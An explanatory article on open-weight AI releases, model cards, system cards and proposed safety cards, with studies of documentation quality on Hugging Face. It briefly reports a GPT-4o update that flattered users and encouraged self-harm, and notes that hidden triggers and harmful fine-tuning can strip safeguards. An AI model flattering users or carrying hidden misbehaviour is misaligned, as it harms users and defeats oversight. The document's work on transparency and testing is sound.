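# Open-source AI safety tools, model cards and public safety testing of openly released models

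## What is an openly released AI model, and who depends on its documentation?

An openly released AI model is one that anyone can download, run on their own computers and change. The developer usually publishes it with a model card, a document that describes what the model is for, what went into it and how it did in tests. Outsiders then run their own tests with free software, in competitions and on public leaderboards. Documentation and testing matter more for these models than for a chatbot that stays on a company's servers, because once the files are public, the developer can't supervise their use or take them back.

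### Weights, training and refusals

A language model is a very large calculation that takes a text as input and works out which piece of text is likely to come next. It produces an answer by repeating this step. The result depends on the model's weights, which are the learned numbers in the calculation. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights, and some have more than a trillion.

Training sets the weights. The computer starts with random numbers, compares the model's predictions with real text, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. It repeats this across trillions of words. The resulting model has learned a great deal but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as questions with good answers. Refusal training is fine-tuning for safety. Developers pair harmful requests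 with refusals, or reward the model for declining, until it usually declines such requests.

Refusal training mostly changes how a model tends to behave and leaves its knowledge in place. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has it, and that later fine-tuning can bring back harmful behaviour even when the person doing it doesn't intend that.

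Nobody can read through a model's weights, which may be a trillion numbers, and list the books, medical records or weapons manuals in its training data. People who download a model can learn what it does by trying it, but they depend largely on the developer's account of how it was made.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source releases

In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and outsiders send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can filter those requests, watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. OpenAI withdrew an update of its model GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than three million downloads a month. If testers found a similar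 fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but the copies people had already downloaded would still work.

An open-weight release includes the model's weights, code to run them and a licence. Anyone who downloads the weights can use the model on confidential data without sending the data to anyone else, and can fine-tune the model for a special purpose. The release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 also let independent groups do safety research on a model close to the best of its time. But users can also switch off any filter that came with the model, because the filter is a separate program.

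The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, uses "open-source" in a stricter sense. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. Besides the weights, the developer must release the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. This includes where the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and a list of the public sources and the data sold by third parties. The developer need not publish all the data because, the initiative explains, some of it cannot legally be shared freely.

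| Release | What outsiders receive | What the developer keeps | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Answers, through an app or programming interface | Weights, data, code and control over use | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra |
| Open-weight | Weights, code to run them, a licence, usually a model card | Training data and often the training code | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Llama |
| Open-source | Weights, all the code, a full account of the data | Data that it cannot share | OLMo, Pythia |

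Most models described as open belong in the middle row. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source offices, list OLMo, Pythia and Amber among the models that meet the definition, and Llama, Mixtral and IBM's Granite among those that do not. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data information that the definition requires. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the largest model repository (a website that stores models and their descriptions). Models whose training data was disclosed and available fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. The paper treats data disclosure as the dividing line, but the full definition also requires the training code, so the share that meets all of it is probably smaller.

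Copyright claims and competition are the obvious reasons for developers to withhold training data, but this is mostly guesswork. In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, the Open Source Initiative complains that outsiders know neither what developers withhold nor why. Full release is possible, as a Swiss public consortium showed when it published the weights, data and training code of its national model. Half of the ten most used models in Mozilla's data carry a licence that the initiative approves, but such a licence covers only the files it comes with and doesn't require anyone to describe the training data. Other developers attach an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. That may be sensible for safety, but a binding policy conflicts with the freedom to use a system for any purpose.

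An outsider checking a model's safety could use a full account of its training data to look for private or dangerous material, or to find out whether questions from a well-known test were included and inflated the model's score. If only the weights are released, they have to infer these things from the model's behaviour.

### The position in late 2026

In early December 2026, the leading open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the leading American one is Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on 1 December. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared them with the best closed models using an index of several benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers). As of 3 December, a publicly available closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier and Ergo's 177 days earlier. Other measures give longer gaps.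 The research organisation Epoch AI found an average gap of four months for the first part of 2026 and, in October, on its *Open-weight models* page, a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity skills. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, much further than the developer's own tests suggested. The estimates differ partly because they use different tests: *How far behind are open models*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Despite the gap, companies have adopted open models quickly. For *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which has a stake in the closed-model maker Anthropic, surveyed 400 American business decision-makers in September. According to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the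 findings, open models' share of the enterprise market rose from 11% to 19% in a year, and 89% of American companies' spending on open models went to Chinese ones, with Kimi alone receiving 61%.

### From the developer to the user

Few people who use an open-weight model get it directly from the company that trained it. Typically, the developer uploads the model to a repository, someone else fine-tunes it, and a company builds the result into a product for the public. Each recipient needs to know things about the model that it cannot discover alone.

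Moonshot AI, which openly released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, knows what data it used, what it filtered out, how it trained the model to refuse requests and which tests went badly. A repository such as Hugging Face has none of this information. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models and needs to identify who made each one, which licence applies and whether it derives from an earlier model. It takes these facts largely from labels that the uploader fills in. The model file is little help, since a model secretly trained to misbehave on a certain cue looks like any other collection of numbers.

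Fine-tuners often start from a compressed version of a model. Large models need expensive hardware, so volunteers and small firms compress them and upload the smaller versions. Longpre and colleagues found that three such groups accounted for over 22% of downloads in the year to August 2025. People who use these versions need to know whether compression changed the model's behaviour, and the original developer, who may never have seen the compressed version, cannot tell them.

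Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, fine-tuned Kimi K2.5. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company compared possible base models on how well they knew programming, kept track of a program's state and predicted Cursor's own code. A fine-tuner can measure all of that itself, but not what the developer removed from the training data. Casper and colleagues note that model cards often omit even how much was removed.

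Cursor then trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large body of data, most of it code, and rewarded it for solving programming tasks. Its score on Cursor's own benchmark rose from 36.0 to 61.3. Training that changed the model's coding this much may also have changed its other behavior, and any safety results from Moonshot describe the model before this training. The main text of Cursor's report covers coding, cost and behavior such as how the model handles interruptions, but it includes no test of whether the finished model, Composer 2, still refuses harmful requests.

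Cursor both fine-tuned the model and sells the product, but often these roles belong to unconnected parties, with several generations of models between them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One version of IBM's Granite had 146 derivatives across five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, thirteen of them compressed copies, and nearly all the later derivatives came from two fine-tuned versions. Across the whole collection, model cards got shorter from parent to child and licences became more permissive, sometimes against the terms of the original. A company that picks a fifth-generation model may therefore get a short model card and a licence that the uploader had no right to grant.

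Many companies have not reached the point of reading model cards because they are unsure which of their models are open-weight. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 27% of the enterprises that answered did not know or could not say with confidence. Developers do see poor documentation as an obstacle, but they cite other problems more often. Mozilla reports that 79% of the developers in its survey use open models. Asked about obstacles, 27% named the cost of computing, 26% security, privacy or compliance, 18% the difficulty of evaluating or comparing models, and 17% poor documentation or learning resources.

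People who use a product built on an open model often know the least about that model. Cursor launched Composer 2, which outsiders could use only through Cursor, without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi. Within hours, a developer outside the company found the base model's name in the product's network traffic, the technology news site VentureBeat reported, and a Cursor co-founder then called the omission a mistake. Cursor also said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Nothing in the episode suggests that Composer 2 was unsafe, but until the developer's discovery, customers had no reason to read Moonshot's model card or check whether using Kimi complied with their employer's rules about suppliers.

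Casper and colleagues warn that long chains also give a single bad actor more places to insert harmful behaviour, and make it harder to establish who is responsible for the damage. According to the Open Source Initiative, about 200 models receive nearly half of all downloads from Hugging Face, so an omission in one of their model cards can affect thousands of products.

### Documents, tools and outside tests

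Documentation is one of three kinds of help for people further down the chain. It records what only the developer knows, but readers have to trust whoever wrote it. A system card is longer than a model card and describes a deployed system, including its safeguards and pre-release tests. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, data, software and licences in a product, and one for Composer 2 would have listed Kimi K2.5.

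Tools let people check some things for themselves. An evaluation framework is software that runs a set of tests on a model, scores the answers and records the results. A fine-tuner can use one to send a model the same harmful requests before and after training and compare how many it carries out. Other tools help with red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model fail in order to find its weaknesses. Red teamers look for requests that benchmarks missed, so they can uncover new problems, but their findings give a poor estimate of how common those problems are. A guard model is a separate model that checks incoming requests or outgoing answers against a content policy. It protects a product only while the operator keeps it switched on.

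Community validation means that people outside the developer, including academics, government institutes, companies and hobbyists, test a released model and publish the results. This provides a check on the developer's own statements. Open weights let these testers run as many tests as their hardware allows without asking permission, examine the model's internal workings, and fine-tune a copy to see which safeguards survive. Their results apply to the exact version they tested, so even a careful test of IBM's original Granite model is not direct evidence about most of its 146 derivatives.

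## What is a model card meant to tell its reader?

A model card should help people who did not build a model decide whether it suits their purpose. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* and presented it at a conference in January 2019. They wanted developers to publish a one- or two-page record with every model they release.

At the time, developers had no standard way to report how well a model worked. Makers of electronic components published datasheets with test results under different conditions, but users of a machine learning model often learned about its faults only after it had failed someone. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women.

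### The nine sections

The proposed card has nine sections. *Model details* covers who made the model and when, its version, type and licence, and where to send questions. The developer's name helps readers spot conflicts of interest, the date indicates which techniques and data were available, and the version number lets users match a known bug to the right release.

Under *intended use*, the developer names the tasks and users it had in mind and the uses it advises against. Mitchell and colleagues took this idea from warning labels on food and toys. A developer might warn that a model does not work on very short texts, or direct users with colour photographs to a different model.

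*Factors* are the things that could change how well the model works, such as the people it is used on, the equipment and the surroundings. A face detector may do worse on some skin types, with some cameras or in poor light. The developer lists the factors that probably matter, then the ones it tested, and explains any difference. A reader can then see, for example, that skin type matters for a face detector but the developer had no suitable data to test its effect.

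The *Metrics* section states which errors the developer measured, how certain the figures are and what decision threshold the developer chose (the score at which the model acts). The choice of errors depends on whose interests are considered, since the operator of a surveillance system wants it to miss few suspects, while the people under surveillance want few false matches. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend publishing all the main error rates and explaining which ones the developer tried hardest to reduce.

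Two sections deal with data. The *evaluation data* should include public datasets, so that others can repeat the tests, and hard cases as well as typical ones. For example, developers should test a model meant for a workplace where most people are alike on people who are rarely there too, such as children and the elderly. The *training data* section should ideally be as detailed, but Mitchell and colleagues accepted that the data might be confidential. In that case they asked for basic facts, such as how much of it came from each group of people.

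*Quantitative analyses* contains the test results, broken down by the chosen factors. *Ethical considerations* covers any sensitive data, possible harms, steps to reduce them, and risks the developer could not estimate. *Caveats and recommendations* is for whatever remains, such as groups missing from the test data or further recommended tests.

### Results for each group

The most distinctive part of the proposal is breaking down the results by group, which Mitchell and colleagues call disaggregated evaluation. Suppose a company tests a comment filter on 10,000 harmless comments, 1,000 of which mention a minority group. The filter wrongly flags 200 of the comments that mention the group (20%) and 180 of the other 9,000 (2%). Comments that mention the group account for more than half of the mistakes, but the overall error rate is only 3.8%. A website owner who saw only that figure might find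 the filter acceptable, without knowing that it would flag one in five harmless comments that mention the group.

Real filters have similar faults. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) examined three common filters for images that are "not safe for work". The filters wrongly flagged pictures of women more often than pictures of men, even when they showed everyday activities.

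Looking at one characteristic at a time can also hide a problem. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a failed lawsuit from 1976, in which Emma DeGraffenreid argued that General Motors discriminated against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company could not have done so because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories, but the secretaries were white. A model can likewise perform acceptably for women and for Black people but poorly for Black women, so the card should report results for combinations of groups.

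This requires labels for the people in the test data, and labels for race or gender can be wrong or intrusive. Mitchell and colleagues prefer labels that people chose for themselves. If someone else assigned the labels, the developer should say so.

One of the paper's two example cards is for a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. Its developers intended it for uses such as adding cartoon smiles to pictures, and warned against using it to judge emotions. When the model labelled older men as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed more real smiles among men than among women. Someone picking out cheerful holiday photos could tolerate missed smiles more easily than false ones. The card also states that the test did not cover race or skin type.

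The other card is for Perspective API's toxicity model, which scores how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. The researchers put different identity terms into the same template sentences and compared the first version of the model with the fifth. The first version did badly on sentences containing "gay", "lesbian" or "homosexual", while the fifth treated the terms more equally. A card for the first version would have misled users of the fifth, so Mitchell and colleagues want a new card with every release.

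Both examples do a single job, and testers can count their mistakes. A language model is harder to fit into the format because people use it for thousands of tasks, and nobody can list every factor that matters. Google now describes a typical card in four parts: a summary of the model, its uses and limitations, the hardware and software behind it, and its evaluation. The evaluation part covers performance as well as safety tests such as red teaming. Factors and ethical considerations no longer have their own headings, although a developer can still report results by group.

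In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) suggest that the original format may have encouraged thin writing on ethics, because it left the idea vague and put it near the end. They drew up a more specific list of 43 requirements from ethics guidelines, documentation formats and existing cards. A longer list makes omissions easier to see, but developers can still fill it in dishonestly. Mitchell and colleagues had already conceded that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and recommended outside audits and adversarial testing alongside it.

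### Datasheets, system cards and bills of materials

A model card describes the model itself, while other documents describe its training data, describe the product built around it, or list its components.

| Document | What it describes | Who uses it | A question it can help with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | One trained model, its purpose, results and limits | People choosing or adapting a model | Does this filter work on comments about minority groups? |
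| Datasheet | One dataset, where it came from and how people labelled it | People training or auditing a model | Who decided which comments were toxic? |
| System card | A deployed product, including its safeguards | Customers, researchers and regulators | What happens when a user makes a forbidden request? |
| AI bill of materials | The models, data, software and licences in a product | Security, purchasing and legal staff | Which of our products contain Kimi K2.5? |

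Datasheets for datasets came before model cards, and Mitchell and colleagues designed model cards to be used alongside them. Details such as who labelled the data, what instructions they received and how often they agreed belong in the datasheet. A dataset can go into many models, so a separate document saves each developer from describing it again. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) goes further and moves all the information about data out of the model card into a data card. Someone who downloads only the model may never see the data card.

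System cards are useful because a product's behaviour depends on more than its model. OpenAI's system card for its image generator, *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, describes filters that check the user's text and any uploaded pictures before the model starts, and another check on the finished image before the user sees it. Someone who tested only the image model would miss these checks. IBM's FactSheets, an older format, also cover whole systems. Puhlfürß and colleagues compared three documentation formats and found that only FactSheets included a question about how developers would keep a system accurate after launch.

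AI bills of materials are modelled on the lists of components that software companies keep to find every product affected by a flaw. If researchers discovered a hidden fault in Kimi K2.5, a company with such lists could search them for the model's name instead of having to ask its suppliers, some of whom might not know whether they use it. The lists do not show whether a component is safe, so they work best if each entry links to a model card for that exact version.

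### Model cards on Hugging Face

On Hugging Face, a model card is a text file stored with the model. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the site adopted this form after Mitchell moved there from Google. The main part uses Markdown, a way of marking headings and lists in plain text. A header above it uses YAML, a format that pairs each field name with a value. For example, a fine-tuner might write "license: apache-2.0" on one line and the original model's name after "base_model:" on another.

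The site's software reads a model's licence and parent model from these fields. If the uploader doesn't name the parent, anyone tracing the model's origins has to find the connection some other way. The header is also a poor place for a warning that takes a paragraph to explain, so a model can be easy to find in a search and still have almost no safety information.

Hugging Face offers a template for model cards, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) lists the company's web tool and guidebook for writing them. But the sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional, as Chae and colleagues point out, and uploaders often write little in them. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, the card for a filter that detects unsuitable images, has "More information needed" in the fields for developer, language and licence. To describe the intended users, it quotes the card of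 CLIP, the filter's parent model, whose developers had AI researchers in mind. A company deciding whether to put the filter in a product learns little from this.

### OpenAI's card for gpt-oss

OpenAI published the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* in August 2025 with the company's two open-weight models. It contains much of what Mitchell and colleagues asked for at the start of a card. The models handle only text, can use tools such as web search and a Python interpreter, and let users choose how much reasoning to apply to a task. They come with a standard open-source licence, Apache 2.0, and a usage policy.

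OpenAI says it wrote a model card for gpt-oss, not a system card, because other people will build the models into many different systems and decide how to keep those systems safe. The models follow OpenAI's safety policies by default, but a business may have to add its own safeguards to match the protection in OpenAI's products. This is probably the most important information in the card for a company planning a customer service chatbot. The filters around ChatGPT are absent when the company runs gpt-oss on its own servers, so a good experience with ChatGPT is not evidence that gpt-oss will be equally safe there.

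The safety tests differ from those in the 2019 examples. OpenAI checked whether the larger model had reached its threshold for "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, or AI self-improvement, and found that it had not. Because anyone can retrain the model, OpenAI also tested copies that it had fine-tuned for harm.

These results mattered mainly for the decision to release the model, since they concern dangers that one user's precautions could not contain. A model that is far from able to help anyone build a weapon can still give a customer bad medical advice, so the company with the chatbot needs results for the requests its own customers are likely to make. If a card has none, the company will have to run those tests itself.

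### The card for a child-safety classifier

A more recent card from the same company is closer to the original proposal. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material. Websites usually look for such material by hash matching, which compares each upload with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have already identified. New images have no fingerprint on file, so a classifier estimates from the picture itself whether it shows abuse. OpenAI provides its classifier free to approved organisations through a programming interface.

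According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), this is the first published model card for such a classifier. ROOST is not a neutral observer, because it worked with OpenAI to connect the classifier to Coop, ROOST's free program for reviewing and reporting harmful content. It attributes the lack of earlier cards to the difficulty of testing and the legal limits on handling the images. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, add that companies fear criticism or liability if they admit to faults. Mitchell and ROOST's Camille François are among the article's authors.

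This card matters more than most because outsiders can hardly check the results. Possessing the images is a crime in most countries, so a university can't build its own test set as it would for a comment filter. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit that receives reports of abuse material and holds restricted data from past cases.

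A website needs basic facts about how a company built its classifier to judge what the classifier is likely to miss. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes how some developers train on real child abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age. The second method avoids handling illegal material but can miss abuse if the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit.

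A classifier of this kind gives each image a score, and the website chooses the threshold for flagging an image. Recall is the share of abusive images that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged images that are abusive. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, so the website finds more abuse but its reviewers also see more harmless images.

The card gives the classifier's recall, the share of abusive images it catches, for different groups. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. ROOST notes that results were also weaker for the youngest children, and that OpenAI had not yet tested the classifier on video.

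A website can plan around these figures. It shouldn't treat an image as safe because the classifier did not flag it, and should keep using hash matching and user reports. If it has enough reviewers, it can lower the threshold to catch more of the images that the classifier tends to miss. It needs another method for video. It can't find a fairer product by comparing cards, because the competitors haven't published any. Their classifiers may have the same gap or a worse one, and it would be a pity if OpenAI lost customers because it was the only company to disclose its own.

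Precision is harder to carry over from a test to a real website because it depends on how common abuse is. For example, a classifier might catch 90% of abusive images and wrongly flag one harmless image in a thousand. On a test set of 1,000 abusive and 1,000 harmless images, it flags 900 correctly and one wrongly, so its precision is almost 100%. On a website with a million uploads, ten of them abusive, the same classifier flags nine correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so its precision is below 1%. OpenAI explains this problem in its card, and a website operator who ignored it might hire far too few reviewers.

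OpenAI therefore also tested the classifier on images that its users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that the company estimated the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, so a flagged image would be about twice as likely to show abuse. OpenAI's reviewers would have much less work and less exposure to disturbing pictures. Another website would see the same reduction in work only if its uploads and existing tool were similar to OpenAI's.

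Early partners' figures measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material, which is a measure of precision. SafetyKit found that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is recall for one type of image. At invideo AI, a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban, but that share also depends on the company's rules for bans. The fal figure is the most useful for deciding what to automate. If a similar website closed accounts over high-confidence flags without human review, 28 of every 100 flags it acted on would be ones that fal's reviewers would not have confirmed as new abuse material. OpenAI gives access only to organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, which seems right given these numbers.

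### The proposed safety card

The classifier's card describes a model that stays on OpenAI's servers. A card for an open-weight model also has to be useful to people who will change the model, and Chae and colleagues argue that most such cards are not. They examined the cards of 500 popular models on Hugging Face and found that many safety sections rely on general warnings, for example that a model may produce harmful content. A fine-tuner can't learn from such a warning what the developer tested or when the safeguards failed. They propose a separate "safety card" with three main parts.

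The first part covers upstream influences. A developer names the model it started from, any merging or further training, and any models that influenced the new one without sharing weights. Developers often train on text from another company's model, or use another model to judge which of two answers is better. The new model can acquire the other model's behaviour this way, including what it refuses. In the template's example, a developer that trained on text from Gemini 3.5 warns that its model may have inherited safety behaviour that nobody has fully checked. The developer also estimates how much of the training data came from such sources.

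In the part on safety training, the developer lists each stage and says whether the feedback came from humans, an AI model or both. If an AI model gave feedback, the developer names the model and gives the share of its judgements that people checked. The developer also answers questions about red teaming, including whether the testers were outsiders and whether it acted on what they found.

For the safety tests, the developer records how the model responds to direct harmful requests, reworded requests, fictional framings and pressure over several turns. For example, the model might refuse 95% of direct requests. The developer also records the number of test questions, the date, whether people or another model scored the answers, whether the results were compared with those of the original model, and how much effort it took to remove the safeguards.

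Scores on standard safety benchmarks are optional. Chae and colleagues consider a model's origins more important, because its safety can't be fully understood without knowing which other models influenced it. But knowing the origins mainly helps a reader decide what to look for. Someone fine-tuning a model who learns it was trained on Gemini's answers still has to test whether it refuses dangerous requests.

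The template could also be stricter about evidence. Many of its entries are tick boxes, and a tick beside "refuses explicit self-harm instructions" does not show how often the model refused. Only the optional benchmark section includes a question on whether outsiders can get the test code and data, but nobody can properly repeat a test without them, however carefully the developer has described it.

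The most practical rule is that a safety card applies only to one release, and that anyone who changes the model should update the card and repeat the safety tests. They may refer to the original card but should not copy it word for word. If the people who adapted IBM's Granite had followed this rule, a company choosing a fifth-generation version could have traced each change and seen which tests were still current. Chae and colleagues suggest making the card machine-readable so that repositories could eventually pass the information along automatically.

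The safety card takes more work than the 2019 card, which was one or two pages. It runs to several pages and requires new tests after significant changes. A large company can manage that, but a volunteer who compresses models may not bother. Chae and colleagues respond that their readers are technical people who can use detailed information, unlike shoppers faced with a long privacy notice, but this doesn't reduce the volunteer's work. A shorter form for small changes, with the parent model's name, the change made and a few repeated tests, would probably get more use. The researchers also acknowledge that developers may leave out unflattering facts, and that nobody has yet measured whether better documentation reduces misuse.

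## How complete and accurate are the model cards of open models?

Almost every popular open model has a model card, but most cards explain how to run the model much better than they describe its risks. Estimates of the share of models that come with safety information range from about 2% to 75%, because researchers looked at different models and used different definitions of safety information.

### How many models have a card

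In the broadest count, Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face had a model card. The missing third is less alarming than it sounds, because the total includes everything people had uploaded, even experiments that hardly anyone downloaded. But half of the cards have fewer than about 240 words, and the shortest has 11 characters. The average is 436 words, though a few enormous files raise it, including one of 2.8 million words.

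A model card may omit evaluations or risks, so Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues looked for both in *Responsible AI in the OSS*. They started with the 700,072 repositories on Hugging Face in June 2024 and removed those that had restricted access or no model ready for use. Of the 456,545 that remained, 15.9% had documentation of an evaluation and 2.2%, or about 10,000 models, had documentation of risks.

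Chae and colleagues found much higher figures among the 500 most downloaded models on the site in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had some safety-related content.

These results are compatible because the 500 most downloaded models are a tiny part of the site, and many come from large companies such as Google, Meta and Alibaba. Even if all 500 had excellent sections on risk, they would raise the overall percentage in a count as large as Chakraborti and colleagues' by only about a tenth of a point. The later date may also have helped, and Chae and colleagues used a standard that was easier to meet.

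Well-known models usually have a model card, but perhaps only two in three obscure fine-tuned versions do, and few of those cards cover risks.

### What a keyword count can show

Chae and colleagues searched the cards for terms from a list of AI risks drawn up by NIST, the US standards agency. They found terms about information security in 288 cards, terms about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256, and terms about harmful bias in 183.

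This kind of search is fast, and anyone with the list can repeat it. It is most useful when it finds nothing, because a card that never mentions bias almost certainly contains no bias test. A match is weaker evidence, because the sentence "we did not test this model for bias" would count as much as a page of results. The figure of 256 also looks too high to be a count of real tests, since it's unlikely that half of these developers checked whether their models could help someone build a weapon. The search can also miss safety tests if a developer put them in a separate report and only linked to it from the card.

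*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face and recorded whether each topic was covered in detail, only mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards included the model's architecture, its computing requirements and some evaluation results. About 65% addressed safety evaluation and 60% addressed bias, but often only superficially.

The study also found 947 different section names in those 100 cards. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names and information about evaluation under 52. A person can still find the right section, but software that looks for a heading called "Limitations" will miss many limitations listed under other headings.

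*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) was the strictest check and produced the worst result. It covered the 500 most downloaded models for sentiment analysis, which label a text as positive, negative or neutral. Four people read each model card and judged whether it fully, partly or did not cover each of 39 items, making about 78,000 judgements in all. They found that 96% of the models had no information about bias, risks and limitations, and only about 15% disclosed their training data.

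Sentiment models are small and do one job, so their developers may have seen little to warn about. But a company that uses one to decide which complaints to answer first would want to know if it misclassifies some customers' English. The result probably shouldn't be applied to the large language models in Chae and colleagues' sample, whose developers often have safety staff.

| Researchers | Models | How they checked | Result |
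|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | All 1.86 million on Hugging Face | Looked for a card | 67% had one |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 usable models, 2024 | Looked for documented evaluations and risks | 15.9% had evaluations, 2.2% had risks |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded, 2026 | Searched for safety terms | 99.6% had a card, 75.2% had safety-related content |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 models of many types | Graded how detailed each topic was | About 65% had something on safety evaluation |
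| Kadasi and colleagues | 500 most downloaded sentiment models | Four people read each card | 4% had anything on bias, risks and limitations |

### Reported and measured performance

Even a complete model card can be inaccurate. Kadasi and colleagues tested the 500 sentiment models themselves on tweets, Amazon reviews and financial news, and tested the top models on a new set of Reddit posts. They concluded that about 88% of model authors overstated their models' performance.

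This is the best evidence on the accuracy of ordinary cards, but the 88% can only apply to authors who published a score, and about 80% of the models lacked detailed information about the model, its training and its evaluation. The authors who overstated their results may therefore be a minority of all 500. Most of them probably weren't lying. A model usually does best on text similar to its training data, so a developer who tests it on such text can honestly report a score that other people won't be able to match. The model will still do worse for users than its card suggests, but a card that describes the test data at least lets them expect this.

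Download counts were a poor substitute for accurate cards. When Kadasi and colleagues tested models as downloaded, the popular ones did slightly better, but the correlation between popularity and performance never rose above 0.27, where 1 means that the two rankings match exactly. After the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same data, the more popular ones often did slightly worse. In one example, the model ranked 12th for downloads came 266th on the easier tweets, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the model was made for German and the tweets were in English.

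### Why popular models have longer cards but not safer ones

In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang and colleagues analyzed 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found a moderate association between the new cards and an increase in weekly downloads. The sample was small, but the result weakly suggests that developers can attract more users by writing good cards.

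Two recent studies seem to disagree about whether popular models have more complete cards. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66,909 models and found that the most popular 10% had longer cards than the least popular 80%, with more code examples and more links to software and research papers. Chae and colleagues, however, found that a model's downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of governance-related terms in its card.

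Both findings can be true because the two teams measured different things. Wu and colleagues recorded 31 features of each model, including the card's length and the number of tables, images and code examples, but none of the features concerned safety. If a developer added 600 words of installation instructions and six code examples to a card, it would look more like the cards of popular models in Wu and colleagues' data but contain no more safety information.

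The samples also differ. Wu and colleagues compared popular models with unpopular ones, while all 500 models in the other study were popular. A relationship that is clear across the whole site can disappear among the most popular models, because even the 500th has a great many users and nearly all of them have cards.

Neither team ran an experiment, so it isn't clear that long cards attract users. Well-known companies have staff to write documentation, and people would download their models even without long cards. Installation instructions plausibly help, because people give up on a model they can't get to run. A paragraph on bias makes a model safer to use but no easier to install, so developers who write cards to gain users have little reason to include one.

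The safety content of a model card seems to depend on who made the model. Chae and colleagues found more safety terms in the cards of Google and Meta than in those of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. Cards from the same large developer also had similar wording. Companies apparently settle on a house style and use it for both popular and unpopular models.

Competition may discourage developers from discussing risks. Chakraborti and colleagues analyzed 7,902 open-source models that had enough information to study closely, and found that developers who documented an evaluation were much more likely to document risks too. But among the 789 of these models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by test scores, those with higher scores were less likely to have documentation of risks. One explanation is that a good rank already brings attention, so developers have little to gain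 from listing their model's faults. The leaderboard closed in June 2024, and the developers who competed on it may have been unusually interested in scores.

### Cards for adapted models

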